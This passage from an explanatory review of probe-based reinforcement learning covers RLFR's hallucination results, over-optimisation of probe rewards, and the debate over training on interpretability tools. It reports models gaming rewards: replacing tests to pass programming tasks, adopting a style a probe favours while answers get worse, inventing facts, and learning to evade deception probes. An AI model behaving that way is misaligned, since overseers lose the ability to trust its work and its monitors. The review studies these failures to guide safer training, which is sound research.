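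Neither figure includes the cost of labeling the probes' training data. Gemini checked the five million claims twice in batches of ten, which took about a million requests, and also graded 660,000 revisions. If each request involved one search, the labels would have cost about $58,000 at the same price per search. Adding that to the $3,818 reduces the saving for a single run from 90-fold to between five- and sixfold. Later runs on the same model can reuse the probes, so the overall saving grows with each run.

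Gemma could also grade its own revisions in writing, which would need neither Gemini nor probes. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained a policy on such grades, and the policy hallucinated more.

### Responding to a flag

Before the policy writes a revision, the probes select a claim, and the prompt quotes it with a note that a grader considers it possibly false. The policy only has to decide what to do about that claim, so RLFR trains a model to act on an error signal it has been told about, without having to find the error itself. The prompt's story about a student may also make the task easier, since Tsui found that models correct errors more readily in a user's message than in their own writing.

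The reward also gives the policy little incentive to check whether a flag is correct. Under the published rules, maintaining a claim earns no reward, and the prompt tells the model to maintain one only if it is certain. The two grading probes were trained only on revisions of unsupported claims, so they saw no examples of a revision that made a true claim worse. By the end of training, the policy maintained almost none of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. If the model had been checking each claim against its own knowledge, it would have maintained at least some of them.

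When the finished system runs, the localisation and classification probes scan the policy's answer until they flag a claim. The policy then writes a revision in a separate context, the program inserts it into the answer, and the policy continues from there. The system can repeat this up to 30 times per answer. Goodfire has published a viewer that shows flagged claims and their revisions in Gemma's answers before and after training.

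Training could also change how the policy writes without a monitor, because the same weights produce both answers and revisions. But the updates apply only to the revisions, which average about 180 tokens in sequences of about 3,500. The reward doesn't depend on how one original answer compares with another, and it doesn't fall when an answer contains more flagged claims. Any improvement in the policy's writing without a monitor, such as the measured 10% drop in hallucinations, is therefore a side effect of learning to revise.

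## How much of the gain from probe rewards belongs to the model itself?

With its monitor running, the RLFR system leaves 58% fewer hallucinations in its answers than the original Gemma. The reduction is 10% when the trained model writes alone. The other 48 percentage points depend on probes and a program that run alongside the model, although training also improved how the model responds to them.

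### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues had several versions of the system answer the 999 test prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted and checked the claims in each answer, as it had for the probes' training data. The table gives averages over three random seeds. In the last two rows, the model writes 32 revisions of each flagged claim and the probes help choose one.

| | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, in points |
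|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma, writing alone | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, writing alone | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| Trained Gemma, with revisions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35.4 |
| The same answers, after counting what the revisions did to flagged claims | 7.4 | 12.5 |

Only the first 10 points could be an example of the third case, in which the model acts unaided. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so this gain didn't come from saying less. But the model may have swapped risky claims for safe ones, or for claims too obscure for Gemini to judge true or false, which don't count as hallucinations. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a study of other training methods, reports that long answers often contain filler claims, which can raise a factuality score without adding relevant content. Filler claims appeared in about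 two fifths of the long responses from every method that answered at length.

Some evidence suggests that training changed the model most where it tends to be wrong. According to the paper's appendix, the trained and original models' next-token probabilities differed 24% to 31% more within hallucinated claims than within supported ones. This could reflect an error signal, or it could arise because both models are less certain at those tokens, so that any training would shift their probabilities more.

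The 35 points have more than one source. After each revision, the model continues writing with its own correction or retraction in context, and makes fewer errors in the text that follows. It receives no flags about those later claims, but it wouldn't have made fewer errors in them without the earlier flags. The number of claims per answer also fell, to 59.1, which would account for about a sixth of the drop if the error rate had stayed the same.

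The last 12.5 points belong to the second case, in which the model acts once it is told of the signal. They are a net figure:

direct reduction = [C(F + R) − W(1 − S)] / 17.5

Here C is the number of hallucinations the monitor catches per answer, and F and R are the shares of these that the model fixes and correctly retracts. W is the number of true claims the monitor flags by mistake, and S is the share of those that the model leaves alone. The trained model left none of these true claims alone, so the result is (5.36 × 0.579 − 0.90) / 17.5, or 12.5%. The original Gemma left 37% of them alone when it wrote a single revision, so training made the model less likely to keep a true claim that the monitor had flagged.

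### What training adds

Gemma can work with the same monitor without any training. The next table compares versions of the system, using the counts Prasad and colleagues publish for each. Every version except the one in the last row uses one revision per flag.

| Model | Revisions inserted? | Model alone | Inserted revisions | Direct effect | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3% |
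| Original | Yes | 0 | 25.9 | 5.4 | 31.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | −1.3 | 0 | 10.9 | 9.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | −1.3 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 39.4% |
| RLFR | No | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4% |
| RLFR | Yes | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6% |
| RLFR, best of 32 | Yes | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0% |

Reinforcement learning adds about 25 points whether or not the program inserts the revisions. Ten of those points appear when the model writes alone, and the other 15 appear only when it receives flags. Drawing 32 revisions instead of one adds just 1.4 points to the final system.

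Most of the benefit from inserting revisions doesn't require a trained model, since inserting them already adds 25.9 points with the original Gemma. Training raises the benefit, but the increase may come as much from more revisions as from better ones. The program inserts nothing when the model maintains a claim, and the original model maintained many more claims than the trained one. Inserting the same neutral warning at every flag would help separate the two explanations.

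The direct effect is smaller when the program inserts revisions, because fewer errors are left to catch. The size of each part of the 58% therefore depends on the order in which the parts are counted.

The fine-tuned model is a useful comparison because it learned from revisions too. The number of training steps implies that the researchers used only the roughly 176,000 revisions that Gemini had graded as successful. The model became better at responding to flags, but hallucinated slightly more when writing on its own. (The paper gives this change as −0.01%, but its totals imply −1.3%.) So learning what a good revision looks like was not enough to reduce hallucinations in the model's unaided writing. The researchers evaluated this model with only one seed and tried few settings, so a better-tuned version might have come closer to RLFR.

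The timing of the improvements during reinforcement learning also suggests that the model's unaided gain is more than general caution. After 60 updates, the model resolved 53% of the hallucinations that the monitor correctly flagged, up from 17%, almost entirely by retracting them, but it still produced 17.5 hallucinations per answer when writing alone. By update 360, it resolved about the same share, 52%, but the share it corrected had risen from 3% to 17%, and it produced 15.8 hallucinations per answer when alone. Its unaided writing therefore improved while it was learning to correct claims, not when it first learned to retract them, though longer training could have caused both improvements separately.

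### Following 100 hallucinations

The full system combines the trained model, inserted revisions and 32 drafts per flag. If it writes 100 hallucinations, the monitor catches 56. Of those, the model fixes about 12 (22%), correctly retracts about 20 (36%) and mishandles about 24 (42%).

| Outcome | Hallucinations out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Missed by the monitor | 44 |
| Caught and fixed | 12 |
| Caught and correctly retracted | 20 |
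| Caught but mishandled | 24 |

The system therefore resolves 32 of the 100 hallucinations, far short of the headline 58, because the two figures have different starting points. The 100 are those the model still writes after training and inserted revisions have reduced their number, while the 58 is measured by comparing the final answers with the original Gemma's.

For every 100 hallucinations the original Gemma writes, the trained model writes 90 in the same number of answers, and 55 when the program inserts revisions. The monitor catches 31 of the 55, and the model resolves 18 of those 31. The model also wrongly changes 5 true claims, which count as new errors. That leaves 55 − 18 + 5 = 42, or 58% fewer than the original.

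When a hallucination is resolved, the false claim stays in the answer and the program adds the revision after it, usually beginning with words such as "actually, let me check that". In one test answer, the model cited a 2018 paper on wearable electronics that doesn't exist, then wrote that it wasn't familiar with the paper and that the reader should check the citation. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction. The warning makes the answer better than one with only the false citation, but it is less useful to the reader than a real citation.

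In some of the mishandled cases, the model overcorrected. For example, it named two early makers of surgical instruments, one apparently invented and one real. Its correction denied that either had been a prominent manufacturer, which was false of the real one.

### Probes and written judgments

The experiment most relevant to the knowledge-action gap tested whether Gemma could recognise its own good revisions. The original model wrote 256 revisions of each flagged claim. A program took a majority vote on whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then chose the highest-scoring revision that took the winning action. The scores came either from the probes or from Gemma itself, which graded each revision in writing from 1 to 10.

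| Original Gemma | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Resolved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single revision | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Best of 256, written grades | 5.8% | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Best of 256, probes | 14.0% | 20.4% | 34.5% |

Prasad and colleagues put the probes' advantage at nearly 15 percentage points, but the detailed results average 12.6. Either way, the difference is large, given that both methods chose from the same revisions and took the same majority vote. Gemma's written grades hardly helped. Some of the small gain in the middle row probably comes from the vote, which almost never resulted in maintaining a claim.

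The comparison gives the probes an advantage, however. They were trained on about 628,000 revisions that Gemini had graded with web search, while Gemma had only a prompt telling it how to grade. Part of the gap may therefore exist because Gemma wasn't trained to grade, rather than because it can't put internal information into words. A fairer test would fine-tune Gemma on the same labels to write grades.

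Xie, Zhao and colleagues made that kind of comparison on a different task in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their models judged whether a response met a stated criterion, such as mentioning a particular scientific fact, and GPT-4o supplied the labels. Each model gave a written verdict, and a linear probe predicted the label from the model's activations. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the labels and repeated both tests. They used weighted accuracy for the general prompts and macro-F1, which balances precision and recall across the two verdicts, for the science questions. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

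| Model and test | Written verdict, before | Written verdict, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, general prompts | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.875 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, science | 0.443 | 0.708 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3 8B, general prompts | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.914 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.864 | 0.861 |

For the smaller model, training closed the whole gap on one test and about two thirds of it on the other. For the larger model, training barely helped on science and made the written verdicts worse on general prompts. Some of what looks like unspoken knowledge can therefore reflect a lack of training in giving the verdict, but the amount varies widely.

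RLFR's results don't show whether its training narrows this gap. Finding out would require the trained model to grade revisions in writing again, and the researchers tested written grades only on revisions from the original model. A related gap, between what the model writes and what the probes score highly, did narrow, because the trained model's first attempt is almost as good as the one the probes help select. Using the probes to choose among 32 revisions raised the share of resolved hallucinations from 17.1% to 30.7% for the original Gemma, but only from 52.2% to 55.3% for the trained model.

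This could mean that the model has learned to use the information the probes detect. But reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's outputs more alike, which would leave less variety to select from using the probes. In both cases the model is given a flag, so the result concerns how well it revises claims, not whether it can find its own errors.

### Checks for side effects

Training a model to hallucinate less could weaken its other abilities. On ten standard benchmarks, most of the trained model's scores were within one point of the original's, but its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is unlikely to be chance, though a change in how the model formats its answers could explain it.

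The benchmark tests could also have missed damage to the trained model, because even the original Gemma scored far below Google's reported results in this set-up. It scored 23.3% on MATH, compared with the reported 83.8%, and 72.3% on GSM8K, compared with 94.4%. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting and scoring may be responsible.

In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 pairs, essentially an even split. This suggests that training did not make the writing noticeably worse. But Gemini's instructions included accuracy as a criterion, so the 10% reduction in hallucinations was evidently too small to affect its choices overall.

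Both models wrote alone in that comparison, so it doesn't cover the version that achieves 58%. Answers from that version contain about six revisions on average, and each one interrupts the text. In about 3% of answers, the interruptions derailed the model. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model corrected one detail and later wrote that it wasn't familiar with the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

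### One model, one domain and one grader

These results all come from one 12-billion-parameter model answering factual questions that ask for as much detail as possible. The test prompts cover biography, medicine, law and citations, all of which were also in the training prompts. The three seeds may not be three separate training runs, because the untrained model also has three. This matters because Feng and colleagues found large differences between otherwise identical runs when training a model to solve number puzzles.

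A more serious limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the probes' training labels and also graded the final results. The policy learned to write revisions that the probes scored highly, and the probes had learned to predict Gemini's verdicts. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad revision, training would encourage such revisions and the evaluation would count them as successes.

Vague revisions are one way this might happen. In a passage on cardiac arrest, the model gave a specific, apparently made-up motorway crash as an example of what causes low blood volume. Its revision named general causes instead, such as severe bleeding and dehydration, and Gemini graded the claim as fixed, as it did with the invented 2010 cancer study. If Gemini graded the probes' training data in the same way, the policy could learn to replace false details with generalities and still be counted as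 successful. Web search and the researchers' manual checks reduce the risk of grading errors, but a different grader or human fact-checkers would provide stronger evidence.

The concern is realistic because other factuality rewards have had similar problems. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared the rewards used by several earlier methods with independent benchmarks and concluded that the rewards favored length, format or brevity rather than the factuality the benchmarks measured. RLFR uses a different reward, and its evaluation does count individual claims, but the comparison did not include it.

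### Later work with frozen probes

The closest follow-ups apply similar rewards to other tasks and do not repeat the hallucination experiment. In *Drop the Act* (2026), Parekh and Goyal used a frozen probe to discourage padded reasoning, which is any step a model writes after it could already give the right answer. To label the probe's training data, they stopped the model after each step, made it answer, and counted every step after the first correct answer as padding.

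During reinforcement learning, a correct response earned no reward if the probe's average padding score was too high. The trained model then ran without the probe, so any improvement came from the model itself, unlike most of RLFR's 58%. The table shows the share of responses that the probe classified as padded. For tool use, it instead shows the average share of padded planning blocks.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training with the probe |
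|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Programming | 26.7% | 7.6% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Parekh and Goyal summarise this as reductions of between 11% and 100%, but the 100% is a drop from three padded responses to none out of 500. The programming results are much better evidence. GPT-4.1, which had no access to the probe's scores, judged 73% of responses free of padding after training with the probe, compared with 49% after ordinary training. A length penalty made responses shorter but increased padding to 37.4%, so the probe's reward did more than encourage brevity.

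Accuracy did not clearly improve. On the programming test, the best score during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the final models solved 21.4% of the problems with ordinary training and 18.3% with the probe. The model learned to stop writing when no more text was needed, which is easier than recognising a false answer.

Xie and colleagues also used their probes as rewards, training Qwen3 4B to answer science questions. With rewards from a probe on the 1.7B model, its score against the criteria rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With rewards from the 8B model's written verdicts, the score rose to 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained model's response to the original's in 72 of 100 pairs. Here too, the improvement remained without the probe.

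But when both rewards came from the 8B model, written verdicts did better than the probe (0.594 against 0.506), even though the probe had judged fixed responses more accurately. The probe gave many of the policy's responses scores near the limit, which may have left too little difference between them to guide training. It also read a separate model's activations, so the policy was not learning from its own error signal.

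Goodfire has since extended the approach to training on preferences between pairs of responses. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, deliberately taught Llama 3.1 8B traits such as overconfidence by changing the training responses for 5% of prompts. They then subtracted a score for the trait from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the response shows the trait, and λ sets the size of the correction. The correction substantially reduced the traits compared with training on the altered data alone. Internal scores can therefore shape how a model writes after training, but an overconfident tone is easier to identify than a false claim. Even an accurate probe for errors can make a poor reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), Yeung and Ramaswamy found that adding a nearly perfect correctness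 probe to the reward made a small model's performance collapse.

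## What happens to a probe when a model is trained on its score?

Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, yet their model got much worse when they trained it on the probe's score. A probe is trained on answers the model already gives. When the model is then trained on the score, it produces new kinds of answers, and training favours those that score highest, whether or not they are right. If the score rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, the model has over-optimised the score.

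### A perfect ranking can still be a bad reward

Suppose a probe gives an answer 0.6 for being correct and another 0.4 for a confident style, because the two often went together in its training data. One policy is right 55% of the time and uses the style in 30% of its answers. A second policy is right only 30% of the time but always uses the style. Their average scores are

first policy: 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.45

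second policy: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.58

The less accurate policy gets the higher reward, even though the probe gives every right answer at least 0.6 and every wrong one at most 0.4. Its AUROC is therefore 1.0 for both policies, and it would be ideal for choosing among several drafts. Unlike AUROC, the average reward also depends on the size of the scores and on how often the policy writes each kind of answer.

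Training on this score wouldn't always lead to the second policy. A right answer in the confident style scores 1.0, so a model that could easily learn both would do so. The danger is greatest when the style is much easier to learn than the task, or when it replaces the work needed to get the answer right.

If researchers have a reliable way to check answers, they can multiply the probe's score by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the first policy uses the style equally often in right and wrong answers, its right answers score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.72 on average. Its reward is then 0.55 × 0.72 ≈ 0.40, compared with 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.30 for the second policy, so the more accurate policy earns the higher reward.

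*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model rewarded style. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and the policy exploited this until its training collapsed.

### One probe as selector and as reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy could measure over-optimisation exactly because a program checked every answer. In their experiment, a Stanford course project from June 2026, Qwen2.5 0.5B played Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. They first trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. This made the error signal easier to detect. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.98, up from 0.91 before the training.

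The probe worked well for selecting answers. Using it to pick one of 16 answers to each puzzle raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When it was used to withhold the less promising half of the answers, 98% of the rest were right.

The researchers then used the probe's score as the entire reward and used the checker only to monitor the results. Run A started from the model already trained on the checker's verdicts, and run B started from the version before that training.

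| Training step | Run A, probe's score | Run A, checker's score | Run B, probe's score | Run B, checker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the checker's score began to fall after about 20 steps and ended 25 points lower than it started. The drop was larger on separate test puzzles, where the share of correct first answers fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. In run B, that share fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. Judged by the probe's score alone, both runs would have seemed to be going very well.

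The policy in run B learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of this style, such as "let me", "step by step" and numbered steps. After ordinary training on the checker's verdicts, 15% of responses contained at least three of them, and responses with more markers were more often correct (a correlation of 0.32). In run B, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was close to zero. For one puzzle with a target of 25, the run B model gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

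Tidy reasoning and correct arithmetic tended to occur together in the probe's training data, so the probe was not trained to ignore this style. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training probes on right and wrong solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose, but they did not test this. Such training might not be enough, since the policy in run A reached the same high score with a different style, writing long responses with many answers.

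They also report that training gave the probe's direction some influence over the model's answers. Before run A, steering along it did no better than steering in a random direction. Afterwards, it did 8.3 points better at one strength. This is weak evidence, because most of that gap arose from the random direction lowering accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. At twice the strength, the random direction did better. The test also used only 97 partial responses.

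The evidence that the probe fails as a reward comes from two training runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. In a model three times as large, the probe's AUROC was 0.974 and using it to select among 16 answers gained 8.6 points, but the researchers did not have the computing budget to test it as a reward there. A larger model might learn the arithmetic more easily and gain less from the style, or it might find the probe's weaknesses faster.

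### Designs that keep the checker in charge

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two ways of using the probe in training without giving it full control of the reward. The first multiplies the two scores:

r = c × p

Here p is the probe's score and c is the checker's, which is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one and 0 for an unreadable one. A wrong answer can never earn more than 0.1, however well it is written. After 100 steps, 61.1% of the model's first answers were right, compared with 58.3% after training on the checker alone. The difference could be due to chance (p-value ≈ 0.18, counting one response per puzzle), but there was no collapse. This reward still lets the probe influence style, because a right answer in the favoured style earns more than a plain one.

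In the second design, the model writes eight responses to each puzzle, the probe picks four, and only those four affect the training. The checker supplies their rewards. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again too close to 58.3% to count as an improvement. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, so choosing which responses to learn from also changed how the model wrote. (The habit of giving several answers turned out to stem from a fault in the evaluation set-up, so this change is hard to interpret.)

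A third design uses the probe only as a baseline, the number that training subtracts from the reward to get a response's advantage. For response i in a group of G responses to the same prompt, the advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ / (G − 1)

The reward rᵢ comes from the checker, and the baseline is the average of the probe's scores vⱼ for the other responses. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0 and the other three responses in its group have probe scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. Its baseline is 0.53 and its advantage is −0.53. The advantage would be the same whether its own probe score were 0.1 or 0.9, so the policy can't increase a wrong answer's advantage by raising that answer's probe score.

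The baseline also leaves the target of training unchanged on average. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in proportion to A∇log π(y), where π(y) is the probability the policy gives to response y, and ∇ is the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. The baseline's average contribution to this change, leaving aside its minus sign, is

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

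The sums run over all possible responses. The first step replaces ∇log π(y) with ∇π(y)/π(y), so the probabilities cancel. The last two steps use the fact that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The baseline b can move outside the sum only if it does not depend on y, so it leaves out the response's own score. The model draws each response independently, so the other responses' scores do not depend on y. If the baseline included the response's own score, the sum would not be zero, and training would slightly penalise responses for scoring well on the probe. Rules that cap the size of an update, such as the one in RLFR, also make the result approximate.

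A good baseline makes the updates less noisy, which can speed up learning. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this design but did not run the comparison, and they claim no gain in accuracy. The usual baseline, the average reward of the other responses, already removes much of the noise.

All three designs need a checker during training, so they suit puzzles and programming but can't replace the probe reward where it would be most useful, on long factual answers with no answer key. RLFR's ratings of wording can't serve as the checker there, because they don't measure whether a revision is true.

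### Why RLFR did not collapse

In RLFR, by contrast, the revisions improved during training, and Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose among 32 revisions of each flagged claim, once with activations from the frozen copy of the original model and once with activations from the trained model. The shares of claims fixed and correctly retracted were essentially the same both times. They conclude that training preserved the probes' ranking of revisions.

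This test has little power to detect damage. The trained model's first revision was already almost as good as the one the probes chose from 32, so even if the probes had lost all ability to rank revisions, the system would have lost only about three points. The comparison also used a single seed. Scoring a fixed set of good and bad revisions with both sets of activations would be a better test.

Even so, RLFR clearly avoided the kind of collapse seen in Countdown. One possible reason is where the probe read its activations. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe had fixed weights, but it read from a copy of the model that they replaced with the latest version in each round, so the policy could raise its score by changing either its text or how it represented that text. In RLFR, only changes to the text could affect the score.

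Freezing the copy can't be the whole explanation, because the Countdown policy exploited its probe mainly through the text, and a frozen copy would have processed the same text. RLFR's probes were also much larger than the Countdown probe and were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded revisions, including many that sounded confident but were wrong. RLFR's policy could also earn reward easily and honestly by retracting a claim, an option that a small model that is bad at arithmetic doesn't have in Countdown.

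A failure would also be easier to detect in the Countdown study than in RLFR. The Countdown checker is exact and independent of the probe, whereas RLFR relied on Gemini's verdicts for both its probes and its final results. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might make evading the probes easier than learning the intended behaviour.

### Why accuracy before training predicts so little

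Larger experiments on probes in training come from research on reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task as intended. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems with a flaw that let the model replace the tests used to mark its code. They penalised responses that a probe or a second language model flagged as cheating, and repeated each set-up with ten random seeds. With the simplest version of either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

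A probe penalty had worked better in a 2025 version of the experiment, where it prevented reward hacking in every run, with three seeds per set-up, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. That probe had learned from examples of the same kind of cheating, while the standard probe in the 2026 study learned from other tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from earlier runs of the same task, it also suppressed the behaviour. But the probe became less reliable in runs with new seeds, where its scores for the same text were 0.32 lower on average when computed from the trained model's activations instead of the original model's.

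Unlike the probes in RLFR, these probes read the policy's own activations. In the runs with a simple probe penalty, the policies first exploited mistakes that the probe already made on the original model's activations. The activations shifted later, when cheating was already common. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model would therefore have prevented the shift but not the earlier exploitation.

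The pattern of a monitor's mistakes can matter more than their number. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes give a policy nothing to learn, as the rewards show. Code earned 0.5 for running and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are

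cheating: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The honest attempt passes about 35% of the time and is falsely flagged 10% of the time, and it still earns more. But a policy that found a form of cheating the monitor always missed would earn 3.5. So a probe's average accuracy on existing data gives little idea of how well it will work as a reward. For an error probe, it would be more useful to look for a recognisable kind of wrong answer that the probe consistently scores as right.

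Runs in which the monitor's penalty made up more of the reward had less cheating, but the probes' scores also shifted more. With the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Screening, which drops flagged responses from training, avoided the shift in the probe's scores. It did not always prevent reward hacking, because the model could still learn from cheating that the probe missed.

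In some tasks, a probe isn't needed. In a small arithmetic experiment in 2026, a planted bug rewarded Qwen2.5 0.5B for copying a wrong number from the prompt. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt detected it perfectly. When the model had to show several lines of working, which would have made cheating harder to see, it solved the problems honestly. This was a single run with a very small model, but it supports using a direct check wherever there is one.

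Wong and colleagues' biography task is much closer to the problem of factual errors. The model wrote a paragraph about a historical figure, and its reward was the sum of separate scores for the number of facts, the proportion that were true and the quality of the writing. The policy could therefore gain by inventing facts, much as the policy in the first example gained from its style. A simple probe penalty did not reduce the hallucinations, and an improved version reduced the hallucination rate by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy learned to invent facts. Using a stronger language model to judge the text, with a lower threshold for flagging it, reduced the rate by 86 points.

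This result complicates the case for RLFR, since both projects used attention probes to reduce hallucinations by reinforcement learning. But the biography reward encouraged the policy to add facts and relied on the probe to restrain it, whereas RLFR rewarded the policy for revising claims that a monitor had already flagged. RLFR's probes were also trained on Gemma's own writing on the same kinds of questions, while the biography probe was trained on other data. The comparison suggests that a probe reward is safer when no other part of the reward conflicts with it.

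*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against probes for deception can produce either honest models or models that merely pass the probe, depending on the size of the penalty and how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Probes are a tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Many AI safety researchers hope to use such tools to find problems in a finished model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. They worry that a tool will no longer be reliable for this once it has been used in training. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the Most Forbidden Technique" in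 2025. He proposed that developers train only on a model's final output and reserve everything else for detecting misbehaviour.

If a model was trained against a probe, a good score on that probe could mean either that the problem has gone or that the probe has stopped detecting it. A probe that took no part in training can still provide evidence about the model. Teachers keep exam questions secret for a similar reason, because a high mark no longer shows that students know the subject if they have practised on the exact questions.

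Goodfire became the focus of the dispute in February 2026. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. In one example, a model trained on maths solutions written in a pirate's voice would learn both the maths and the voice. Deleting the "pirate" direction from each weight update fails because the model learns to represent the voice another way. Goodfire calls this fighting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and says methods that avoid such a fight have held up in its experiments.

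Its main evidence about probes is RLFR. Goodfire reports that the frozen-copy design held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that a probe can still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The second finding is less reassuring if it refers to the probe that flags claims, because RLFR never rewarded the policy for avoiding flags. Evidence that the probes that supplied the reward still work would be stronger, but the test of those probes had little statistical power.

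Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing, so that the test remains an independent check. Training needs tools that use little enough compute to run millions of times, while a test before release can use slower tools that need more compute. Goodfire describes this as hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model. It also concedes that tools may fail together if they rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information.

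Wong and colleagues' results give some reason for that concern. After they trained policies against one language-model judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training dropped by 30% to 34%. All four judges read the same text with the same prompt, so they were probably more alike than a linear probe and a slow, thorough investigation of the model would be. Still, testing with a different tool doesn't guarantee an independent result.

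Replies to *goodfire and training on interpretability* raise a related objection to choosing what a model learns from each update. The method would be safe only if researchers could interpret every part of the update. Otherwise, the model could learn the unwanted behaviour through the parts they don't understand.

Steven Byrnes accepts most of the warning in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He thinks straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea, but defends a possible exception based on the human brain. People can feel compassion for a distant friend just because they believe the friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to the content of beliefs. Byrnes argues that this works because rewards change a person's desires without directly changing the beliefs that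 triggered them. A language model has no such separation, so a reward based on its activations can also change those activations.

RLFR's frozen copy creates this kind of separation. But Byrnes later added that if a system happens to produce deceptive behaviour that the detector misses, the reward will still reinforce that behaviour. This applies to RLFR too.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and is one of Wong's co-authors, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that the question is worth studying. He points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. Activations might even help to specify goals that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew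 someone was watching. He also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to be the final check that critics want to protect.

Nanda expects the risk to depend on the method. Training usually takes the easiest route to a higher reward, so a probe has to be very robust if fooling it is the only way to do well, but much less so if there is an acceptable alternative. Wong and colleagues found some support for this. When they added easier programming problems, where honest attempts were more likely to succeed, the share of runs without a monitor that ended in reward hacking fell from 100% to 60%.

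He is more worried about retraining a probe repeatedly during training than about using a fixed one. A fixed probe may stop working, but researchers can probably train a new one on the finished model. Repeatedly replacing the probe pushes the model to become unreadable to any such probe. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if a model had shifted its activations once in a way that a new probe could still read, it would probably keep shifting them in the same way.

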